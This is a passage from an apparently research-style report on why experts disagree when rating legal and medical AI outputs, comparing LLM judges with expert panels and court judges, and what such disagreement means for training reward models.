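The two studies of single criteria fit the expectation that experts agree more about shorter work. Answers in Legal Research Bench averaged between about 350 and 2,320 words, depending on the model, while MA-Bench allowed up to 3,000 words, and the attorneys in the first study agreed more than the planners in the second. But the researchers had chosen the attorneys' questions for their objective answers, and the planners had to handle reversed criteria. Either difference could explain the gap in agreement. Among the studies of whole scores, LEXAM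 appears to have the shortest answers, since the professors' model answers average only 248 words. Yet its weighted kappa of 0.49 is lower than BenGER's intraclass correlation of 0.63, even though BenGER's solutions often ran to more than a thousand words when a language model wrote them.

Comparisons within a study are more useful, because the raters and the format stay the same. In the Thai examination, alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions and −0.34 on the five answers to the third. That difference is far larger than any in the table, even though all three questions called for the same kind of essay. Five answers are very few, but the scores leave little doubt that a single gap in the grading rules caused most of the disagreement.

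MA-Bench also sorts its criteria by the reasoning they require. Some concern facts stated in one document, some require the writer to combine several documents, and some require an inference that appears in none of them. The LLM judge's kappa with the planners' majority was 0.53, 0.56 and 0.51 for the three groups. These figures give no sign that more demanding criteria produced less consistent verdicts, though they don't directly measure how often the planners agreed with each other.

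Dividing a judgment into more criteria can lower or raise agreement. Two lawyers who agree on most criteria will agree less often on the complete set, as the previous section showed. But in Legal Research Bench, an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion, and agreement on that overall verdict was 87.9%, slightly higher than on individual criteria. Two lawyers who find different faults in an answer both fail it, so their disagreement about the details doesn't affect the verdict.

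A proper test of the effect of length would give the same experts short and long versions of the same documents, with the gap in quality held constant. None of these studies did this, but they do show that trained people often disagree about long work, and that how much they disagree can vary sharply between questions in the same format.

### Why can an LLM judge agree with the panel more than the experts do?

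Several of these studies also tested LLM judges, and in some of the results the judges appear to score higher on agreement than the professionals. In Legal Research Bench, three LLM judges matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 86.5% to 87.4% of criteria, with kappas of 0.708 to 0.726. The attorneys' own figures were 83.4% and 0.644. In MA-Bench, the LLM judge had a kappa of 0.54 with the planners' majority, while pairs of planners averaged 0.43.

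Much of this advantage comes from comparing the LLM judge with the experts' majority verdict, but each expert with other individual experts. Suppose four planners each give the right verdict on 80% of criteria and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree 68% of the time. When the four don't split evenly, their majority is right 97% of the time, because the other planners outvote a lone mistake. A fifth, equally accurate planner would agree with that majority 78% of the time. Even a rater who was right on only 70% of criteria would agree with it 69% of the time, and so would appear to match the planners, who agree with each other 68% of the time but are more accurate.

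Leaving out evenly split criteria helps the LLM judge further, because these are often the hardest ones. MA-Bench measured the judge against the majority on the 164 criteria that had one, while the planners' agreement with each other covers all 190. Fortunately, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also made two fairer comparisons:

| Comparison in MA-Bench | LLM judge's kappa | Planners' kappa |
|---|---|---|
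| Judge against the majority of all four, planners against each other | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Both against individual planners | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Both against the majority of three other planners | 0.46 | 0.52 |

For the third row, the researchers set aside each planner in turn and compared both that planner and the LLM judge with the majority of the other three. The judge agrees with the majority slightly less than the planners do. The true gap may be a little larger, because the researchers chose between two versions of the judge's scoring instructions by checking which agreed better with these same planners.

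Legal Research Bench provides less evidence. If 83.4% is the agreement between pairs of attorneys, then each attorney matched the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria on average, more than any of the LLM judges did. But this comparison favors the attorneys, because each attorney's vote helped form the majority. The published figures therefore don't show whether attorneys or LLM judges would match the majority more often in a fair comparison.

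In the LEXAM comparison, Fan and colleagues combined three language models into one judge by taking the lowest of their scores. They compared the judge with each of the three experts in turn, measuring how far the judge's score and that expert's score were from the average of the other two experts' scores. The judge was closer than the expert on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert. This is good evidence that the judge's scores were near the center of the panel's.

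A score can be close to the experts' average and still be wrong. Suppose three experts score an answer 3, 6 and 9, an LLM judge gives it a 6, and we compare the judge with each expert by their distance from the average of the other two. The judge is 1.5 points from the average of the second and third experts, while the first expert is 4.5 points away. The judge beats the third expert by the same margin and ties with the second. The result would be the same even if only the first expert had noticed that the answer relied on a repealed statute.

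In BenGER, the LLM judge's performance depended on who had written the solution. On the 30 solutions written by people, with or without AI help, its scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average. A fourth reviewer as reliable as the others would have reached about 0.73, so the judge did about as well as another person. On the 15 solutions written by language models, the judge's correlation was 0.64, while a fourth reviewer would have reached about 0.77. Fifteen solutions are too few to establish that the judge is worse on text written by language models, but that is the kind of text a reward model has to score.

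LLM judges can also agree with each other because they share a standard. On the 15 Thai answers, three leading models had an alpha of 0.77, about twice the examiners' 0.36. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the test to 26 models from many developers. None of them reproduced Examiner A's reading of the three contested answers. On those answers, 22 models averaged 5 or more, in or near the range of Examiners B and C. Three averaged between that range and A's, and one small model averaged 2.33, close to A but not consistently in A's range.

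A developer who chose an LLM judge for its agreement with most of the examiners would almost certainly get one that scores these answers as B and C did. The judge's labels would be more consistent than the examiners', but A's objection would no longer appear in the data, and nobody would have decided whether an answer that omits the decisive provision should receive a 1 or a 7.

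## Why do competent experts prefer different answers?

The Thai examiners disagreed because their grading rules set no score for one kind of omission. Experts also disagree when the rules are clear, because they value different qualities or have different clients in mind, and sometimes because they don't have time to check everything.

### Experts can agree on every part and disagree on the whole

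Take a new pair of memos. A litigator and an in-house lawyer both think memo A is 2 points better than memo B on legal analysis and 1 point better on completeness, but 2 points worse on practical advice and 1 point worse on brevity. To choose between the memos, each lawyer also has to decide how much each quality counts:

| Quality | A's lead over B | Litigator's weight | Weighted lead | In-house lawyer's weight | Weighted lead |
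|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | +2 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Completeness | +1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Practical advice | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Brevity | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | 1.0 | +0.7 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

The litigator prefers A by 0.7 points, and the in-house lawyer prefers B by the same margin. Neither has made a mistake, and each would probably choose the same way next month. A lawyer with weights halfway between theirs would rate the two memos equally.

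Differences in weighting only matter when each memo is better on at least one quality. If A were better on all four, both lawyers would choose it. Experts can therefore split evenly over two very different memos and still agree about two similar ones.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in *JudgeProfile* by asking raters about single qualities separately from the overall choice. On 21 pairs of chatbot replies, seven people agreed 92.8% of the time about which reply had more of a given quality, but only 57.6% about which was better. The researchers had picked pairs on which LLM judges disagreed about the winner, so low agreement on the overall choice was to be expected. The raters also compared only two or three qualities per pair, so they may have disagreed about others they weren't asked about.

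The same study also ran a much larger test of 21 LLM judges, using 50,013 pairs and 87 qualities. Even when two judges agreed on every quality that could be compared, with at least 20 such qualities, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each quality. The weights differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61, but hardly changed when re-estimated for the same judge on different data.

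Differences in how people weight qualities don't explain all the disagreement. When two LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of individual qualities overall, but on only 64.2% of comparisons of factual accuracy, where chance agreement would be 50%. The judges often disagreed about which reply was more accurate, and accuracy matters a great deal in legal and clinical work.

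### The request leaves out the client

How much a lawyer values practical advice often depends on who she thinks the client is. A tenant who asks about ending a lease early may not mention whether she can afford a lawsuit or has already found new premises. A lawyer who pictures a café owner with two months' rent in the bank will prefer a memo with clear instructions, while one who pictures a retail chain with its own legal department will prefer a memo with the full analysis. If the request described the client, both lawyers might choose the same memo.

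Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested this idea on ordinary chatbot requests. They added context as follow-up questions and answers, such as whether someone asking about the health effects of coffee has high blood pressure. Three crowd workers compared each pair of replies. The workers agreed about 3 to 5 percentage points more often when they had the context. They were also less likely to justify their choices by style, and the context sometimes changed which of two language models won more comparisons.

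The gain in agreement is modest, and context may not explain all of it. Workers who saw the context first also had to mark whether each reply met each of the user's stated needs, which gave them a checklist the other workers lacked. The effect could be larger for a lease memo, since the right advice depends heavily on the client, but crowd workers' choices about chatbot replies can't show that.

Missing context is also only one of several common causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two collections of chatbot comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had labeled each pair. The researchers read samples of the pairs that divided raters and recorded what they thought had caused the split, allowing more than one cause per pair:

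| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these disagreements reflect individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. The table offers some support for this, but two replies often differ in length whether or not raters disagree about them. To show that length caused the disagreements, the researchers would need to know how often replies also differed in length when all the raters agreed. They would also need to ask the same raters again to show that the preferences are stable.

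### Criteria that experts cannot list

Experts often recognize good work without being able to say in advance what makes it good. Lawyers call this capacity judgment, and Guha argues in *LegalBench2* that legal quality is often a matter of degree, on which experts may reasonably disagree. The benchmark therefore collects several attorneys' preferences between pairs of responses, on tasks ranging from litigation to civil legal aid. Guha's description makes a case for measuring judgment but includes no results. There is some evidence for the idea in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where attorneys' side-by-side choices matched the intended order of quality much better than their scores against written criteria did.

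Criteria that experts can't state cause disagreement only when the experts don't share them. Experienced property lawyers might all sense that a memo is too optimistic about the landlord and choose the other one, without being able to explain why. But if two lawyers have different instincts, they can't find the difference by comparing checklists, and the developer can't resolve it by adding a line to the instructions.

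*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts' stated criteria capture how they score. Three researchers in language technology and six IT professionals scored business proposals that AI systems wrote from patents. They then described their standards, and Lin and colleagues adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert. When the model had only a few examples and a description of the expert's background, it gave the expert's exact score 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's own criteria lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one.

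The experts may not have scored by the criteria they wrote down. They wrote the criteria after scoring, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these may be rationalizations. Alternatively, the model may have been bad at applying written criteria. Six of the seven drops were smaller than five percentage points, and a more capable model might have made better use of the same text. A better test would give one expert's criteria to another expert and see whether she could predict the first expert's scores.

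Lin and colleagues also found that the model matched experts 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% of the time on innovativeness. Even on a ten-point scale, random guessing would do better than 4%, so the model was probably scoring innovativeness consistently too high or too low, a fault that reveals little about how the experts judged. Lin and colleagues suggest instead that innovativeness is harder because it depends on outside knowledge and values, but the model reached 34% on market size, which also requires outside knowledge.

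### The same expert on another day

Experts also disagree with themselves, which limits how often they can agree with each other. Suppose two lawyers have identical standards, and for any pair of memos, both have the same probability of choosing memo A. They will agree with each other exactly as often as each would agree with her own earlier choices if she had forgotten them. If experts agree with themselves more often than with their colleagues, that is evidence of stable differences between them.

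*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how consistent ordinary people are. Ten participants recruited online compared pairs of chatbot replies, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one reply "much better" (74% of 46 comparisons) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59% of 29). The difference is plausible, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

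These people were not professionals, but the requests came from their own chat histories, so unlike most experts, they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. They could answer "about the same", so some of the changes were probably moves to a tie rather than reversals. If every change were a reversal and random error affected every label equally, 68% consistency would imply a flip rate of 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

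If lawyers were equally inconsistent, two lawyers with identical standards would agree only 68% of the time. That is close to the 66.2% agreement in JudgmentBench, so low agreement alone can't show that lawyers have different standards. A 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues found similar inconsistency among annotators, who contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks (cited in *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens's 2026 survey of research on annotator disagreement).

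Some retest data on experts comes from Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*. Six physicians rated answers to patients' questions, and each rated six of the answers again at the end of the study. The table compares how often they repeated their own ratings with how often they matched a colleague's. The last column converts the study's kappa values to percentages, assuming three rating categories:

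| Question about the whole answer | Same physician, two occasions | Two different physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 97% | 83% |
| Does it address the question? | 86% | 81% |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 47% | 49% |

On correctness, the physicians were more consistent with themselves than with each other, which suggests that some of their differences were stable. On risks, they matched their own earlier ratings no more often than they matched their colleagues', so random inconsistency could explain all the disagreement there. Bologna and colleagues point out that judging risk communication means thinking about what an answer should have included. A physician may think of different missing warnings each time she reads the same answer.

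These figures are tentative. Each percentage in the middle column comes from only 36 repeated ratings, and the physicians may have remembered some of their earlier answers. The other column covers many more answers, which may have been harder or easier to rate than the repeated ones.

Lin and colleagues also asked their experts to rescore some proposals after about three months. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. The study doesn't report the number of scores, but all three percentages are multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been as few as eight. A one-point change also might not change which of two proposals an expert prefers.

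### What raters do when they cannot check everything

Checking long documents takes time. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study spent about four minutes on each answer, and the answers averaged roughly 100 words. At that pace, comparing two 2,000-word memos would take more than two and a half hours. A rater with only half an hour has to leave most claims unchecked and rely on features she can see at a glance, such as length, headings, a confident tone or the number of citations. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

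Satisficing can make the majority wrong. Suppose memo A looks better than memo B, but a court has overruled one of the ten cases A relies on. Each lawyer has time to check three of the ten, chosen at random, so she has a 30% chance of finding the problem. If she finds it, she chooses B; otherwise, she chooses A. A majority of three lawyers will choose A 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven will choose it 92% of the time. Everyone who misses the overruled case makes the same mistake, so extra labels make the wrong choice look more certain.

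Bologna and colleagues suspect that length influenced their physicians in this way. When the physicians rated whole answers for correctness, doctors' answers scored 0.78 out of 1, while two language models' answers scored 0.92 and 0.93. When they rated the answers one sentence at a time, the doctors' answers scored 0.99, and the models' scored 0.98 and 0.93. The doctors' answers were the shortest, but length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because they averaged 106 tokens (word fragments) and GPT-4's averaged only 124. The doctors' answers may also have left out important information, which would lower the whole answer's rating without making any sentence false. The section on rubrics covers the measured effect of length on lawyers' choices.

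Raters do produce more useful labels when they have better means of checking. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same people label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and measured how much each set improved a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

| What the raters had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two replies | +0.4 |
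| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging it | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | +3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the benefit of the guidelines is uncertain. The gain with tools is too large to be explained by that difference, although some of it may come from the AI assistants' opinions about the replies rather than from better checking.

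Gaps in expertise also leave raters relying on appearances, but more time won't help. A property lawyer who knows little about insolvency will keep overlooking the same kinds of error. Similarly, a medical license doesn't guarantee expertise on every medical question. The physicians in CQA-Eval rated answers about primary care, but their specialties included radiology, pathology and surgery.

### Which causes average out?

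Researchers sort these causes in different ways. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats inattention, mistakes and unclear guidelines as noise that better methods can remove, and disagreement based on personal beliefs and experience as signal that researchers should preserve. Xu and Jurgens instead distinguish random from systematic sources of disagreement, and note that ambiguous tasks can lead to systematic differences in interpretation.

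Unclear guidelines are a case where the two approaches come apart. The gap in the Thai grading rules was a flaw that the Bar Council could fix with one more rule. Until it does, collecting more scores from the same three examiners won't help. A developer therefore needs to know both whether a disagreement would average out and whether clearer instructions would remove it:

| Cause | Type | What could reduce it |
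|---|---|---|
| Different weights | Systematic | A decision by the developer about what matters most |
| Different assumed clients | Systematic if each expert keeps picturing the same client | Describing the client in the request |
| Different unstated criteria | Systematic if each expert applies hers consistently | Discussing examples, if experts can find the difference |
| Passing inattention or fatigue | Random | More labels, shorter sessions |
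| Too little time to check | Random in who finds an error; systematic in the shortcuts raters share | More time, better tools |
| Gaps in expertise | Systematic | Matching experts to subjects |

The types in the table don't always apply. Fatigue, for example, causes random noise only if raters see the documents in different orders. If everyone reaches the longest memos at the end of the day, those memos will always get the least careful reading. An expert's institutional role can also produce systematic disagreement, as may happen when an appellate judge reviews a trial judge's decision.

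Several causes can also affect the same label. A lawyer whose weights fall halfway between the litigator's and the in-house lawyer's has no clear preference between their two memos, so skimming one paragraph could change her choice. A small slip would not change the choice of the litigator, who prefers one memo by 0.7 points. On the same pair, random error is therefore more likely to change the labels of experts who find the choice close.

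## What does disagreement between trial and appellate judges show?

Trial and appellate judges learn the same law but do different work, so comparing their labels would be a good test of whether professional role produces systematic disagreement. No published study appears to have asked both groups to rate the same documents or AI outputs and reported Fleiss' kappa. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a set of magistrate-level legal tasks for language models, reports "inter-judge agreement", but its judges are four LLMs. They ranked the tested models almost identically (Kendall's W = 0.984).

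The evidence on court judges is less direct. Official statistics show how often appellate judges overturn trial judges, and a few researchers have had many court judges decide the same case file.

### The two jobs

A trial judge is the first to hear a dispute. She decides which witnesses to believe and applies the law to the facts she has found, usually with many other cases waiting. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes how heavy this load can be in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In 2024, Pakistan's trial courts had about 82% of the country's 2.26 million pending cases.

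An appellate judge usually sits with colleagues and reviews the trial record for legal errors. She rarely sees a witness and may not hear the lawyers argue. In the year to September 2025, US federal panels decided 76.2% of appeals on the written briefs alone, according to U.S. Courts. But her ruling may bind later cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) explains that federal appeals courts often have the last word on questions of law because the US Supreme Court decides few cases.

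The contrast is weaker in routine appeals. U.S. Courts also reports that 85.9% of federal appellate opinions that year were unpublished, which generally means they don't bind later courts. An appellate judge writing an unpublished opinion has less reason to worry about how her wording will read in another dispute.

In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen asked 12 UK judges about their work and where AI might help. The judges wouldn't let AI find the facts in a trial, since that can depend on who is telling the truth. They saw more room for AI on appeal, where the facts are mostly settled and one judge called setting them out "extremely tedious". Most of the Supreme Court justices wanted to keep writing their own legal reasoning. The group included five Supreme Court justices but only one County Court judge, so the study offers more evidence about appellate work than about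 everyday trials.

Trial and appellate judges could give different preference labels because their roles differ. Suppose a tenant leaves early and her landlord sues for the remaining rent. She says his agent told her she could go, and the agent denies it. A language model drafts two rulings in her favor. Draft A goes through the testimony in detail, explains why the agent isn't believable, and covers the law in a paragraph. Draft B covers the testimony in a paragraph and carefully explains when a spoken promise can change a written lease. A trial judge might choose A because the case depends on whom she believed. An appellate judge might choose B because it lets her check the legal test and would be more useful to later courts.

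This is only a prediction. Many appellate judges used to be trial judges, and trial judges have reason to write rulings that will survive an appeal, so each group may care more about the other's needs than the example implies.

### Why reversal rates don't measure agreement

The reversal rates below come from U.S. Courts, The Texas Lawbook, Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, and the Chinese court statistics that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite in *AppellateGen*.

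| Court | Period | Share reversed | Who decides whether the court hears the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts of appeals | Year to September 2025 | 7.9% | Mostly the losing party |
| Chinese second-instance courts | 2021 to 2023 | 10% to 11% | Mostly the losing party |
| Texas Supreme Court, argued cases | 2024–2025 term | 72.3% | Mostly the court |
| US Supreme Court | 2024–2025 term | 74.6% | Mostly the court |

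The two supreme courts reverse far more often largely because they choose most of their cases and have less reason to choose a ruling they would leave alone. The federal appeals figure also depends on how U.S. Courts counts appeals. It counts a ruling affirmed in part and reversed in part as affirmed, and it includes dismissed appeals in the total. Of the appeals that ended in affirmance or reversal, 10.5% ended in reversal.

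None of these percentages measures how often trial and appellate judges would decide a case the same way. Suppose trial judges make 1,000 rulings and the losing parties appeal 100. The appellate judges would have decided 30 of those differently, but they reverse only 8. The official reversal rate is 8%, even though the appellate judges disagree with 30% of the appealed rulings. Nobody knows how many of the other 900 they would have decided differently.

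The 22 rulings survive despite disagreement because of the rules that govern appeals. In US federal courts, a panel decides questions of law afresh, but it can overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if the finding is clearly wrong, and a discretionary decision only if it falls outside the choices the law allows a reasonable trial judge. Even if the panel would have believed the landlord's agent, it must normally accept the finding of the trial judge who watched him testify. It can also find a legal error and still affirm because the error did not change the result.

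The panel's decision isn't independent either, because appellate judges read the trial judge's ruling before they decide, and her reasoning may persuade them. Similarly, if a developer showed a lawyer which memo her colleague had chosen before she chose, their agreement would partly reflect the colleague's influence.

Judges can therefore disagree a lot, even within the appellate court, while reversal rates stay low. Copus and Hübert (2025), in *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes*, estimate that at least 38% of cases in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, could be decided differently depending only on which panel of judges hears them. Yet that court reversed just 7.2% of appeals in the year to September 2025. The chance that two random panels would disagree may be lower than 38%, because most panels might agree even on a case that some would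 decide differently. Still, the estimate suggests that a different panel would have reversed some of the rulings that survived.

Appellate courts also reverse rulings without disagreeing with how the trial judge assessed the case she had before her. Yang and colleagues note that in civil-law systems such as China's, appellate courts can re-examine the facts and accept new evidence. In Washington, D.C., the federal appeals court reversed 153 of 176 criminal rulings (86.9%) in the year to September 2025, compared with 7.5% nationally. U.S. Courts gives no reason, but a likely one is the presidential pardons of January 2025 for the attack on the Capitol, which came while many defendants' appeals were pending. If so, most of those reversals had nothing to do with the quality of the trial judges' work.

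### Many court judges, one file

Researchers can avoid these problems by giving many judges the same file and having each decide it alone. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, did this with 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Over six weeks, they sent out 30 presentence reports, which describe a crime and the person convicted of it, and asked for a sentence in each case. Twenty of the reports were broadly representative of the courts' ordinary work.

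In one of these cases, from the extortion and racketeering category, sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In a forgery case, at least six of 39 trial judges chose an open-ended commitment under a youth sentencing law, while more than half chose probation. The trial judges all agreed on whether to send the offender to prison in only four of 20 cases.

Partridge and Eldridge's ranked lists of sentences allow a rough estimate of kappa, which they didn't calculate. Two trial judges picked at random would have agreed about 72% of the time on whether to imprison the offender, which gives a kappa of about 0.4. The published ranks leave some votes uncertain, so the true figure could be between about 0.3 and 0.55. That is similar to the agreement among legal experts estimated earlier, although these trial judges all had the same job.

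Partridge and Eldridge acknowledge that trial judges may take less care over a sentence that nobody will serve. To check whether inexperience explained the spread, they looked only at the sentences that trial judges appointed before 1969 gave in eight familiar types of case. Those sentences varied almost as widely.

Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, studied 232 candidates who sentenced the same defendant in a Polish judicial examination. The candidates had six and a half hours to decide the sentence from a court file of more than 100 pages, and they knew their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would have chosen the same type of sentence only about 39% of the time. The candidates weren't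 yet experienced court judges, but carelessness is unlikely to explain the variation when they had so much time and so much at stake.

Fleiss' kappa would be meaningless for this examination. It estimates chance agreement from the pooled labels, and with only one file, those are the same labels whose agreement it measures. Kappa would therefore be about zero however the candidates split.

Court judges can also share an influence that none of them mentions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the defendant, as well as the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, but affirmation rates differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written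 reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Only 32 judges took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain. When developers ask experts to explain their labels, the explanations may likewise leave out what decided the choice.

An LLM judge might not respond to the same things as a human judge. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner discussed a war crimes case with sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. Sympathy influenced human judges at the margins, while AI models followed the law. The models were also completely consistent on which jurisdiction's law applied, while the human judges' answers varied. Posner compared the models to law students, who also tend to apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want law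 students as judges.

### Strictness explains little of the disagreement

Partridge and Eldridge found that almost all trial judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others. Preference labels would remove much of this disagreement if it came from some judges being consistently harsher than others, as they do with strict and lenient graders. More experience on the federal bench didn't bring the judges' sentences closer together.

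Later studies of real cases found a similar pattern. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes research on panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States, where several court judges decide the same case. The common research assumption that a stricter judge is stricter in every case failed up to half the time. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied Canadian refugee appeals and estimated that judges who approve the same share of claimants still disagree on 13% of them.

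This kind of disagreement would remain in preference labels. Suppose one trial judge is harder on fraud and another is harder on violence. Their average sentences might be the same, but they could still disagree about which of two offenders deserves more time in prison.

These studies don't show how much of the disagreement is stable. In the 1974 experiment, no judge sentenced the same file twice, so a trial judge who was severe in one case and lenient in the next might have had firm views about each kind of crime, or might have given different sentences on another day.

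### How two consistent groups produce a middling kappa

Suppose three trial judges and three appellate judges compare ten pairs of draft rulings. All six judges agree on six of the pairs, choosing draft A in three and draft B in the other three. On the remaining four pairs, all the trial judges choose one draft and all the appellate judges choose the other.

Six people form 15 twosomes. When all six agree, so does every twosome. When the two groups split, only the three twosomes within each group agree, which is 6 of 15, or 0.4. Average agreement is therefore:

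P = (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.76

The six court judges cast 60 votes, and A and B receive 30 each, so chance agreement is 0.5. The usual formula then gives:

κ = (0.76 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.52

A kappa of that size is conventionally called "moderate" agreement. But if the developer calculates kappa separately for the trial judges and the appellate judges, it is 1 in each group, because every judge always follows their group's standard.

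A developer who saw only the 0.52 might blame random error. If all six court judges shared one standard and made independent mistakes at the same rate, a flip rate of about 14% would produce the same kappa. The votes would look quite different, though:

| Vote on a pair | Two consistent groups | Expected from random error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 6 pairs | 4.1 pairs |
| 5 to 1 | 0 pairs | 3.9 pairs |
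| 4 to 2 | 0 pairs | 1.6 pairs |
| 3 to 3 | 4 pairs | 0.3 pairs |

When mistakes are random, lone dissenters are common and even splits are rare. But even splits don't prove by themselves that the judges apply two standards, because the four pairs may have been so close that everyone was guessing. To rule out guessing, the developer needs to know who cast each vote. If six judges guess, the chance that they split exactly along trial and appellate lines is 1 in 32 for any one pair, and about one in a million for all four.

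More votes wouldn't resolve these pairs. A seventh court judge would break all four ties in favor of whichever group she came from. The developer would then have ten clear majority labels, but four of them would depend on whether it had hired another trial judge or another appellate judge.

Real panels are less clear-cut than the example. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five annotators judged how well one legal sentence preserved the meaning of another. Agreement across all five was weak, but three generally gave similar scores and awarded more perfect tens, while the other two often scored like each other. The comparison appears to rely on how often each annotator used each score, so it suggests two standards but doesn't establish them. Two people can give the same number of tens to entirely different sentences, so the developer in the example would still need to compare the annotators' choices pair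 by pair.

### Appeals as quality labels

Courts produce huge numbers of appeal decisions that could serve as ready-made labels. Above the Law (2021) suggests reversal frequency as one possible measure of a trial judge's work, reasoning that a reversal means, in some sense, that she made an error. Norris offers some support for using appeals this way. He checked one court judge's decision on a refugee claim against a second court judge's decision on the same claim, and his estimates of each judge's consistency closely matched lawyers' views of that judge's ability. But he relied on a statistical model to separate consistency from strictness, which a raw reversal rate doesn't do.

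The largest recent study to use appeals as a quality measure is an experiment in Pakistan by Mehmood and colleagues. They built JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and court rulings, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges across 118 courts to three groups. One group got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training. In a district with the median level of exposure to the assistant and its targeted training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeal rates fell slightly.

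Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the extra speed doesn't appear to have reduced quality. Random assignment makes this conclusion more convincing than one based on an ordinary comparison of appeal rates. For example, appeals are costly and slow throughout Pakistan, but that alone can't explain a difference linked to randomly assigned access to the assistant.

The appeal rate measures quality even less directly than the reversal rate, because the losing party decides whether to appeal and may never have read the relevant law. If the assistant helped trial judges explain their rulings more clearly, some losing parties might have accepted a wrong result. The additional cases might also have been simpler ones that few people would appeal. Either could lower the appeal rate even if the decisions were no better.

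Besides appeals, the researchers checked readability, the length of judgments, and a quality score from a language model that experts had validated. The quality score rose slightly, but this isn't conclusive either, because trial judges with the assistant produced more text that looked AI-generated, and a language model may rate that style more highly. Still, a serious decline in quality would have had to go undetected by all these measures.

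Using individual appeals to train a reward model would be riskier. In the earlier example, the appellate judges affirmed 92 rulings but would have decided 22 of them differently. If a developer labeled every affirmed ruling as good, 24% of those labels would contradict the appellate judges' view of the case. If the developer also labeled the 900 unappealed rulings as good, those labels would apply to rulings that no appellate judge had reviewed.

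A developer could instead pair each reversed ruling with the appellate ruling that replaced it, and label the appellate one as better. Yang and colleagues collected 7,351 Chinese cases with both trial and appellate rulings, and the higher court reversed 10.7% of them. They used the cases to test whether language models can write appellate judgments, not to train a reward model. The rulings would make seriously flawed preference pairs, because the trial ruling finds facts and the appellate ruling reviews a decision. A reward model could learn to favor text that sounds like an appellate court, even in a memo for a tenant who needs to know what to do next.

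Yang and colleagues' annotations would help with part of the problem because they record new evidence from the appeal and whether the higher court found a mistake of fact, law or procedure. A developer could drop the reversals that depended on new evidence and keep those where the trial judge had misapplied a statute. The labels would cover fewer cases, but each would have a clearer meaning.

Researchers can also create the errors deliberately. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered Chinese criminal judgments so that some had the wrong charge, or a prison term or fine outside the legal limits. They therefore knew the correct answer without an appeal. The most accurate of 14 language models was right 92% of the time about whether a judgment contained an error. This method works well for mistakes that can be checked against a statute, but it can't produce a label for the two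 drafts in the tenant's case, where both rulings are lawful and the judges disagree about what a good ruling should explain.

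## What do noisy labels do to a reward model?

Random error makes a reward model harder to train and test, but with enough labels the model can still learn which document is better. When groups of experts consistently want different things, however, there may be no single answer to learn, and extra labels only make the model more closely match the preferences of the particular experts who labeled the data.

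### From kappa to a flip rate

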